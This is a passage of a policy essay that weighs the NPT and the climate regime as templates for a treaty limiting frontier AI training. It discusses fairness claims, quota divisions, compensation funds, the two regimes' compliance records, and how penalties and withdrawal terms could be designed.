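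The law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach would keep most of these claims out of a treaty. In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), they favour strenuous efforts to help poor countries but doubt that a climate agreement is the place for them. They reject compensation mainly because they do not accept that whole nations are collectively responsible, and partly because it is hard to identify the victims and culprits precisely. Posner and Cass Sunstein had earlier argued, in a 2008 article for the Cato Institute, that standard ideas of distributive and corrective justice fit climate change poorly, though they did not object to the United States being generous if it wanted to be.

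Their case against compensation is weaker for AI, because investigators can sometimes trace harm to one company without blaming a whole nation. Their other objection is at least as strong for AI, since a billion dollars of computing time may do less for a very poor country than a billion dollars of vaccines. A treaty could partly meet that objection by letting countries take cash instead, as O'Keefe's plan would.

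### Compensation and a voice

The NPT provides no compensation to people injured by nuclear tests or to countries that are worse off for forgoing nuclear weapons. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons does require help for victims of nuclear use and testing, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The climate regime supports claims to compensation less than its reputation suggests. It has a fund for loss and damage, but when governments adopted the Paris Agreement they recorded that its article on the subject provides no basis for liability or compensation. Rich countries agreed to help without admitting that they owed anything. A country that wants AI companies to pay damages would therefore be asking for more than the climate treaties give, even if there is a philosophical case for them.

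An AI treaty might also need to collect money for compensation in advance, because a company that caused a trillion-dollar disaster could not pay for it afterwards. Negotiators could require the owners of powerful models to pay into a fund before running them. This would make promises of compensation for large but survivable disasters more credible.

The strongest claim to fairness for AI may be the claim to a voice in making the rules, because it requires only that the decision affects the people who want a say in it. Someone in Barbados is as exposed to a superintelligence as someone in California, so Barbados can make this claim without proving past harm or showing that it could have built anything. The climate template supports this claim much better than the NPT does.

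Bargaining can be unfair even when every government takes part. One of the four questions of justice in Shue's 1993 article is how wealth would have to be distributed for international bargaining to be fair. A government that badly needs computing time may vote for poor terms. Including every government in decisions can also make a treaty slower. If 193 governments had to agree before inspectors could enter a suspicious data centre, the inspectors might arrive too late. Negotiators could give all members equal votes on money and benefits and leave emergency inspections to a smaller body, but that body would then hold the most important power.

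### Dividing a cap on training

Caney calls the polluter-pays principle incomplete, because nobody can say who took too much without knowing what a fair share is. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same problem if they allowed some frontier training. Suppose they permit ten equal-sized runs a year worldwide. The table shows three ways to divide them: by each country's existing share of AI computing power, by population, or equally among the 193 members of the United Nations.

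| | By existing share | By population | Equally per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.5 runs | 0.42 runs | 0.05 runs |
| China | 1.5 runs | 1.7 runs | 0.05 runs |
| Everyone else together | 1 run | 7.9 runs | 9.9 runs |

The existing shares are Epoch AI's estimates for May 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China only about 11 per cent, measured by electrical power. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows the United States and China with nearly all the compute used for frontier training, so everyone else's existing share might be closer to zero than to one run.

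The United States' quota would fall to about an eighteenth of its size if negotiators switched from existing shares to population, and to less than a hundredth if they chose equal shares. China's quota would barely change with a switch to population, so Beijing could support that rule and win support in the Global South without losing anything. The two countries therefore have less common interest in grandfathering existing shares than the five nuclear powers had in the NPT's cut-off date, from which all five gained.

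Giving every country an equal share treats people very unequally, because Nauru, with about 12,000 inhabitants, would get the same quota as India, with nearly 1.5 billion. Neither could do much with it, since about 0.05 runs a year allows one model every 19 years. Such small shares would be useful only if countries could pool or sell them. If the United States bought back the seven runs a year it would lose under division by population, at an invented price of $1 billion each, it would pay $7 billion a year, more than twice the AI fund that Guterres has proposed. A fair quota could therefore raise a lot of money for other countries even if they never trained a model.

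Climate negotiators can divide emissions as fairly as they like without making climate change worse. But moving frontier AI training from one country to twenty would give twenty countries the skills to build something dangerous. The fairest way to divide permission to train is therefore one of the most dangerous, unless countries sell their shares or use them in a joint project.

### When the cap is zero

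A full ban that starts everywhere on the same day ends the argument over quotas, because a country with a 75 per cent share and one with a 4 per cent share would both get nothing. Climate negotiators also aim for zero net emissions, but they can still argue about how much each country may emit until then.

Countries with a grievance would have to base their claims on what the leaders still have when the ban begins. Applying the ban's limit of zero retroactively, so that all past training counts as excessive, would not help them. Caney objects to charging earlier generations for exceeding an equal share that they could not have known was their limit, and AI companies could fairly say the same.

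Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If Epoch's 2025 figures for national shares still hold, the United States has about 12.8 million of them. Dividing the world total by population would leave it with about 720,000. At 2025 prices of up to $31,000 a chip, the difference is worth up to $380 billion. No American president would agree to give that up, and inspectors would not want those chips spread across 190 countries.

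A claim to time on the chips is more realistic, since the hardware could stay in monitored data centres. If the United States reserved a tenth of its capacity for countries other than itself and China, those countries would have about 75 per cent more computing power than they have now. That seems a reasonable request, and it would not help anyone build a forbidden model if the operators checked what people ran.

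A ban would also let the owners of the best existing models keep a lead that rivals could no longer overtake. Because the treaty itself would create this advantage, it gives latecomers a stronger claim than anything in the history of AI does, and they would not have to show that the leaders had done anything wrong. Patents also protect inventors from competition, but usually for only 20 years and in exchange for publishing the invention. A ban might protect the leading models for longer, and the owners would give nothing in return unless negotiators required it. Latecomers could ask for a share of the revenue from those models. The share could rise over time, because the longer the ban lasts, the more of the lead is due to the treaty and the less to the owner's original work.

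The leaders would reply that they are already giving up more than anyone. Investors value AI companies largely for models that don't exist yet, and a halt would wipe out much of that value. This is probably true, and it is a serious objection if fairness depends on how much each side gives up. If fairness depends on what each side has left, as in Shue's example of the three incomes, the leaders would still be far ahead and owe something. Unless negotiators agree on which measure to use, they could argue about compensation for years.

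The table sets each claim against the two templates and against the facts about AI.

| Claim | Nuclear template | Climate template | Premise it needs | Does the premise hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to benefits | Supports it for states that abstain | Supports it, partly on the basis of need | Leaders can share benefits without the danger | Partly, and best for hosted models |
| Reciprocal restraint | Weak support, through talks on disarmament | Supports it, since rich countries go first | Leaders have something dangerous to give up | Yes for new training, less clearly for existing models |
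| Equal treatment | Shuts it out between the five and the rest | Shuts it out between rich and poor | The danger is the same whoever builds the system | Yes for loss of control, disputed for misuse |
| Responsibility for past harm | Shuts it out | Supports it as a reason for rich countries to lead | Foreseeable harm, or use of a limited shared resource | Foreseeable, but the harm is small so far and no budget ran out |
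| Ability to pay | Weak support, since states able to help should do so | Supports it | A common effort and unequal wealth | Yes, where governments accept the effort as theirs |
| Right to development | Supports it for peaceful uses only | Supports it | People need the activity for a decent life | Yes for using AI, mostly no for frontier training |
| Compensation for harm or risk | Shuts it out | Offers aid but shuts out liability | A loss, and somebody who caused or gained from it | Yes for particular incidents and a frozen lead, weakly for past risk |
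| A voice in making rules | Limited, since each of the five can block amendments | Supports it | The decision affects those who want a say | Yes |

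## Whether each regime kept its promises

Under both templates, the states that accepted less received much of their reward as promises, so a government offered a similar AI bargain would want to know whether those promises were kept. The nuclear regime has done well at restraint, but the nuclear powers have done much worse at delivering what they owed in return. The climate regime has produced less restraint, but rich countries have paid substantial sums, though late.

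### How far the NPT held back the bomb

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, up from four in 1963 but well short of the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that no country has built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea, the only member to leave, withdrew three years before its first test in 2006.

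Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while it was a member of the treaty and under inspection. In 1991, during the war over Kuwait, coalition forces found that it had a complete weapon design, and experts later concluded that it might have been less than a year from a test. The treaty's clean record is therefore partly due to a war fought for another reason. Inspectors had mainly checked what Iraq declared. The IAEA then began looking for undeclared work as well, and in 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol that strengthened its inspections, but it still largely missed a site in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

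The small number of nuclear states does not show that the treaty worked, because governments choose whether to join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 countries never want a bomb and 20 do, and that 5 of those 20 will seek one whatever they sign. If the 80 join and the 20 stay out, no member seeks a bomb and a quarter of the non-members do. Comparing the two groups would make the treaty look effective even though it changed no country's behavior.

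In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this problem with a method that CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains. They estimated from measurable facts how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched cases that looked very similar except that only one country had joined. In the matched sample, members had an estimated 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 per cent for non-members. These rates are for countries at higher risk of wanting a bomb, and the rate for a typical country is far lower.

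Matching can only remove differences that researchers can see. Two countries may have the same wealth and enemies, but if one has a leader who privately wants a bomb, that leader has good reason to stay out of the treaty and to hide why. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would need to be quite large to reverse their result. Their result still conflicts with much of the literature. Of 13 statistical studies they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

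Comparing members with non-members could also miss part of the treaty's benefit. A non-member that is reassured by the treaty that its neighbours won't build a bomb may lose interest in building one itself, which makes the two groups look more alike. The NPT probably did reduce proliferation, but nobody can say by how much. The effect also doesn't seem to depend entirely on the superpower partnership that Coe and Vaynman describe, because France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War.

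### What the other states received

According to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, Argentina called the NPT "the disarmament of the disarmed". Governments that joined anyway expected civilian nuclear technology and progress on disarmament.

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the most regular form of help. In the early 2020s its main fund, to which states contribute voluntarily, received around €90 million a year for roughly 150 countries, or about €600,000 each. Much of this pays for useful work on cancer treatment, better crops and radiation safety, but the whole fund is small compared with the several billion euros that a single power reactor costs. The help is also a poor reward for restraint, because the IAEA offers it even to members that have not joined the NPT, such as India and Pakistan.

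Exporting states narrowed what other countries could buy. The Nuclear Suppliers Group published guidelines in 1978 calling for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 1992 its members agreed to supply only countries that had all their nuclear material under inspection, and in 2011 they added further conditions for enrichment and reprocessing. These limits make sense for safety, because turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes little extra work. But the suppliers wrote them without giving a vote to the other countries that have an "inalienable right" to civilian technology under Article IV.

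In September 2008, at American urging, the suppliers exempted India, which had never signed the treaty, from the rule on full inspection. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on testing. It kept its bombs and went on making material for more. The deal did let inspectors see more of India's programme than before, as its supporters said it would. But Brazil and South Africa had opened everything to inspection to qualify for the same trade. The equivalent in AI would be a country that rejects a ban, trains a forbidden model and later gets the restricted chips because the United States wants it as an ally.

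The disarmament record looks better or worse depending on the starting date. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, when the treaty took effect, and about 70,000 in 1986. By January 2025 the total had fallen to 12,241, about a third of the 1970 level, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported by Geo News (2026). Most of the cuts followed the end of the Cold War and came through agreements between Washington and Moscow, so it is hard to know how much Article VI contributed.

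The last of those agreements, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Russia offered to respect the limits for another year, but the United States had not reciprocated when the think tank BASIC published *A Broken Bargain?* (2026). The article reports that all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces and that China, India, Pakistan and North Korea are also expanding theirs. The two largest arsenals are without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

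### The failed conference of May 2026

NPT members met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty. They failed to agree on a final document, as also happened at the 2015 and 2022 reviews.

One explanation is that members were still divided over the war in Iran, which began on 28 February with American and Israeli air strikes. According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, diplomats said that the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the language on Iran "a very important reason" for the impasse and never put the draft forward for adoption. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference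 ends with a whimper*, describes each of the three failures as a deadlock over a single regional issue, which was the Middle East in 2015, Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026.

The other explanation is stalled disarmament. BASIC argues that the treaty loses authority when nuclear powers demand restraint from others without making progress on their own disarmament, and that this does more damage than any single crisis. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons also blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies. Chatham House combines the two explanations, calling Iran the primary cause but reporting that the five recognised nuclear powers set about removing language that called on them to begin disarmament negotiations.

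The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) sets out the changes between drafts. The first draft called for a successor to New START, criticised the expansion of arsenals and stated that the treaty's indefinite extension did not imply a right to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The last draft contained none of this and called instead for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control talks.

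Iran better explains why the conference ended without a document than disarmament does. The American delegate said he had been ready to accept the final draft, and by then the nuclear powers had the disarmament section they wanted. Many other states disliked that section, but there is little sign they would have blocked it, though nobody can be sure because the draft never came to a decision. The disagreement over disarmament is more useful for judging whether the nuclear powers kept their promise, since a successful conference would have endorsed a weaker version of that promise.

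The dispute over Iran also raises a question about what members get for accepting inspections. Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade, and it has not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). But the United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, attacked inspected facilities in a country without nuclear weapons, and Israel has never joined the treaty. A government asked to list its data centres for foreign inspectors might worry that the list could be used to plan an attack.

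### What the climate treaties changed

The world emitted about 22.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1992 and about 38 billion in 2025, an increase of almost 70 per cent. Most of the growth was in countries that the climate convention did not require to cut emissions, including China, whose emissions more than quadrupled. The European Union's greenhouse gas emissions fell by more than a third between 1990 and 2023, while American emissions fell only slightly.

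All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period met their targets, although nine had to buy allowances or credits to do so. Russia and much of eastern Europe met theirs without effort because their industries had collapsed before they signed. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada's emissions were far above its target, and it withdrew before the enforcement branch could penalize it. Its environment minister said that staying in would have cost 14 billion Canadian dollars.

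In a 2012 study, the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto cut domestic emissions by about 7 per cent in the countries it bound. They found no reduction in those countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods. If a German buyer switched from Ruhr steel to Chinese steel, for example, Germany's emissions would fall but global emissions would not. An AI treaty would have the same problem if developers could move their training runs to a country outside it.

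The effect of Paris is harder to measure, because nobody knows what countries would have done without it. When governments adopted it in 2015, projections put warming this century at 3 to 3.5°C. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected about 2.8°C under existing policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if every country carried out its pledge. Solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over the same decade. Paris may have helped by persuading investors that demand would grow, but countries would have bought many of the panels anyway. A similar fall in prices could not make up for a weak treaty on frontier AI, because it would make the dangerous activity easier.

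### Money that arrived late

At Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries set a goal of providing and raising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. By that count, developed countries met the goal two years late and fell a total of $27 billion short in 2020 and 2021.

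Even the 2022 figure of $115.9 billion overstates how much rich countries gave. About two-thirds of the public money was loans, which recipients have to repay. Oxfam counted only grants and the value of below-market interest rates on loans, and estimated the real support in 2022 at $28 billion to $35 billion. Nobody had adjusted the goal for inflation either. American prices rose about 36 per cent between 2009 and 2022, so $115.9 billion bought roughly what $85 billion would have when rich countries made the promise.

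In 2024 governments agreed on a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. An Indian delegate called the result an "optical illusion". The text has no schedule for the years before 2035 and, like the earlier goal, doesn't divide the total among contributing countries.

The fund for loss and damage is further behind. By November 2026 it had received 176 requests from 119 developing countries for about $2.8 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News. A year earlier, governments had pledged a little under $800 million and paid in roughly half. The fund set aside $250 million for its first round of projects, about an eleventh of what countries have requested. The requests also understate the need, because the fund limited each one to $20 million. A Carbon Brief analysis (*COP31*,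 2026) found that Nepal's $20 million claim would meet only 0.7 per cent of its flood costs, which implies that those costs are about as large as the requests from all 119 countries combined.

### Courts and withdrawals

Both regimes have gone before the International Court of Justice. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the court unanimously held that states have binding duties to protect the climate under both climate treaties and general international law. Countries may choose their own pledges under the Paris Agreement, but the court said each pledge must reflect the country's highest possible ambition. A state that breaches its duties may have to stop and promise not to repeat the breach. It may also have to pay compensation if a victim can show that the breach caused the harm. Leaving the Paris Agreement would not remove a state's duties under general international law.

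Advisory opinions aren't binding, and the nuclear precedent is discouraging. In 1996 the same court unanimously read Article VI as a duty to conclude disarmament negotiations, not just to hold them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, later tried to sue the nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan reached a ruling, because the other states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed all three without deciding whether anyone had broken the promise. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the court president's casting vote decided it.

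The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered the United States to leave the Framework Convention, a withdrawal that takes effect a year after formal notice. The country with the largest historical emissions can therefore give up its treaty duty to pay and suffer only damage to its reputation. Poorer countries have little to withhold in response, since refusing to cut their own emissions would hurt them too.

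### What COP31 could still agree on

The annual climate summit, COP31, ended in Antalya, Türkiye, on 22 November 2026, two days late and without an overall agreement. Carbon Brief reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance.

Accounts differ over who was to blame for the pact's collapse. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, say in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance, and that the EU threatened to walk out unless it mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. The EU said it could not support a text that weakened earlier commitments. Sources in the Turkish presidency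 said that Saudi Arabia accepted a reference to fossil fuels and the EU then objected to provisions on trade. Much of the Third World Network's account relies on unnamed sources, but all sides seem to agree that the EU rejected the pact.

Countries adopted decisions on 36 items, including climate finance, adaptation and help for workers in declining industries. Most of these were modest. The Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi, considered the finance decision largely procedural (Down To Earth, 2026). Countries also failed to agree on a starting point for tripling adaptation finance by 2035. At the summit they pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, which needs at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029. Pledges of that size every year would raise a sixth of that minimum over the four years.

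Climate negotiators can lose their main text and still keep the rest, but the NPT conference had no equivalent to those 36 items. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process separately. China objected to taking one part out of a package, Russia also opposed the idea, and the president found no consensus. Members lost a reform that would have required the nuclear powers to discuss their national reports in person with other states.

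### Why the promises failed

| Promise | Fixed amount | Deadline | Penalty for missing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear disarmament talks | No | No | None | Far fewer warheads than in 1986, but no limits on the two largest arsenals since February 2026 |
| Help with civilian nuclear technology | No | No | None | Modest aid, and tighter export rules set by suppliers |
| Kyoto's emission limits | Yes | 2012 | Smaller allowance next time | All who took part fully complied, but one large emitter never joined and another left |
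| $100 billion a year | Yes | 2020 | None | First reached in 2022 |
| Money for loss and damage | No | No | None | Requests several times larger than pledges |

The two promises with a number and a date were kept best. When rich countries missed the $100 billion goal, anyone could see by how much, and the embarrassment may have made them pay more. Nobody could measure compliance with Article VI in the same way. An American official can say that the United States has proposed talks, a Chinese official can say the proposal is a trick, and both can claim to be acting in good faith.

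Five promises are too few to prove that numbers and dates cause governments to deliver. Selection is also a problem, as it was for Fuhrmann and Lupu, because governments are more willing to accept figures they already expect to reach. Still, including exact terms in an AI treaty has little downside. A pledge to "facilitate access to computing power" would repeat the NPT's mistake of vague wording. Inspectors could check whether a country had kept a promise to reserve a tenth of its AI chips for others by a given year, and the amount reserved would grow with the country's total without needing adjustment for inflation.

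Only the Kyoto Protocol's emissions targets carried a real penalty, and Canada withdrew to avoid it. The United States could leave any AI treaty just as easily. A penalty works on a powerful country only if leaving the treaty would be worse for it than accepting the penalty.

One way to arrange that is to collect the money in advance. Suppose the leaders owe other members $10 billion a year and deposit $30 billion before the ban begins. If a payment is late, the fund pays the recipients from the deposit, and the leaders must refill it within six months. A country that leaves forfeits its share. Recipients would then have up to three years to respond to a default before the money ran out. The deposit might not stop a country from leaving if it thought it was about to win a race to superintelligence, but it would help in the more common case of a new government that wants to cut foreign spending.

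Consensus rules would damage an AI treaty more than they have damaged the NPT. NPT members last agreed on a full review document in 2010, and the treaty survived because the physics of uranium has not changed. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a compute limit that members could not change for five years would end up allowing models as capable as ones that need 243 times the limit today. The Montreal Protocol, whose members have phased out nearly all the chemicals it controls, lets a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits for everyone, provided that majority includes most developing and most developed members. That seems a much better template, but the United States and China would have to accept that other members could outvote them on their most valuable industry.

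### Making duties depend on delivery

Negotiators could also give poorer countries a direct remedy by making those countries' duties depend on what the leading countries deliver. Article 4.7 of the climate convention already links how far developing countries carry out their commitments to the finance and technology that developed countries provide. Developed countries still delivered the money late, partly because most developing countries had no binding cuts to suspend.

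In an AI treaty, releasing countries from the ban whenever the leaders miss a payment might be too strong a remedy. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten countries outside the leading group could build a dangerous system, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a year when the ban binds it and a 2 per cent chance in a year when it does not. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 per cent in a year when the ban binds all ten and 18 per cent in a year when it binds none. If the leaders miss a payment one year in ten and each default releases all ten countries, the average risk rises to 2.7 per cent a year. Linking the ban to payment would make people safer only if, without the link, the unpaid countries would abandon the ban more often than one year in ten. A treaty with this link would need an extremely reliable payer.

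Such a threat would also be more credible from a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated. The leaders know that a government that believes a superintelligence would kill its own people does not want to build one over a missed payment. The link would therefore give the most bargaining power to the members least convinced that the treaty is necessary, and none to a country like Barbados that could not build one.

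Poorer countries need something to withhold that hurts the leaders without endangering everyone. World trade law offers a precedent. In 2007, after the United States lost a case about online gambling, arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to suspend $21 million a year of protection for American intellectual property. An AI treaty could let unpaid members tax the leaders' AI services or stop enforcing their software copyrights, up to the value of the missing payment, while the ban and the inspections continued. Antigua has apparently never used its right, though, and a small country that depends on American trade might not dare to. The measures would have a better chance of working if they took effect automatically and members imposed them as a group.

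A link could also work in the other direction, so that a default reduces what the leaders may do. Suppose a country may run a million chips commercially in monitored data centres. If it delivers only 80 per cent of what it owes, it may run only 800,000 until it catches up. This version makes the world slightly safer when somebody defaults, and it penalises the party that broke the promise. Inspectors could check whether the chips were idle, but they could not force anyone to switch them off.

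The terms for leaving a treaty matter as much as the penalties for breaking it, because no link survives if the leader leaves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) looks at earlier treaties for precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns, ended two years after a member gave notice. Japan gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits from the end of 1936. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993 but suspended it before the notice period ran out, so even a short delay can leave room for talks. A battleship took years to build, however, while a country with 100,000 H100s could break MIRI's compute ceiling in under six hours. An AI treaty would therefore need to require a departing country to shut down its largest data centres when it gives notice and keep inspectors there until the notice expires.
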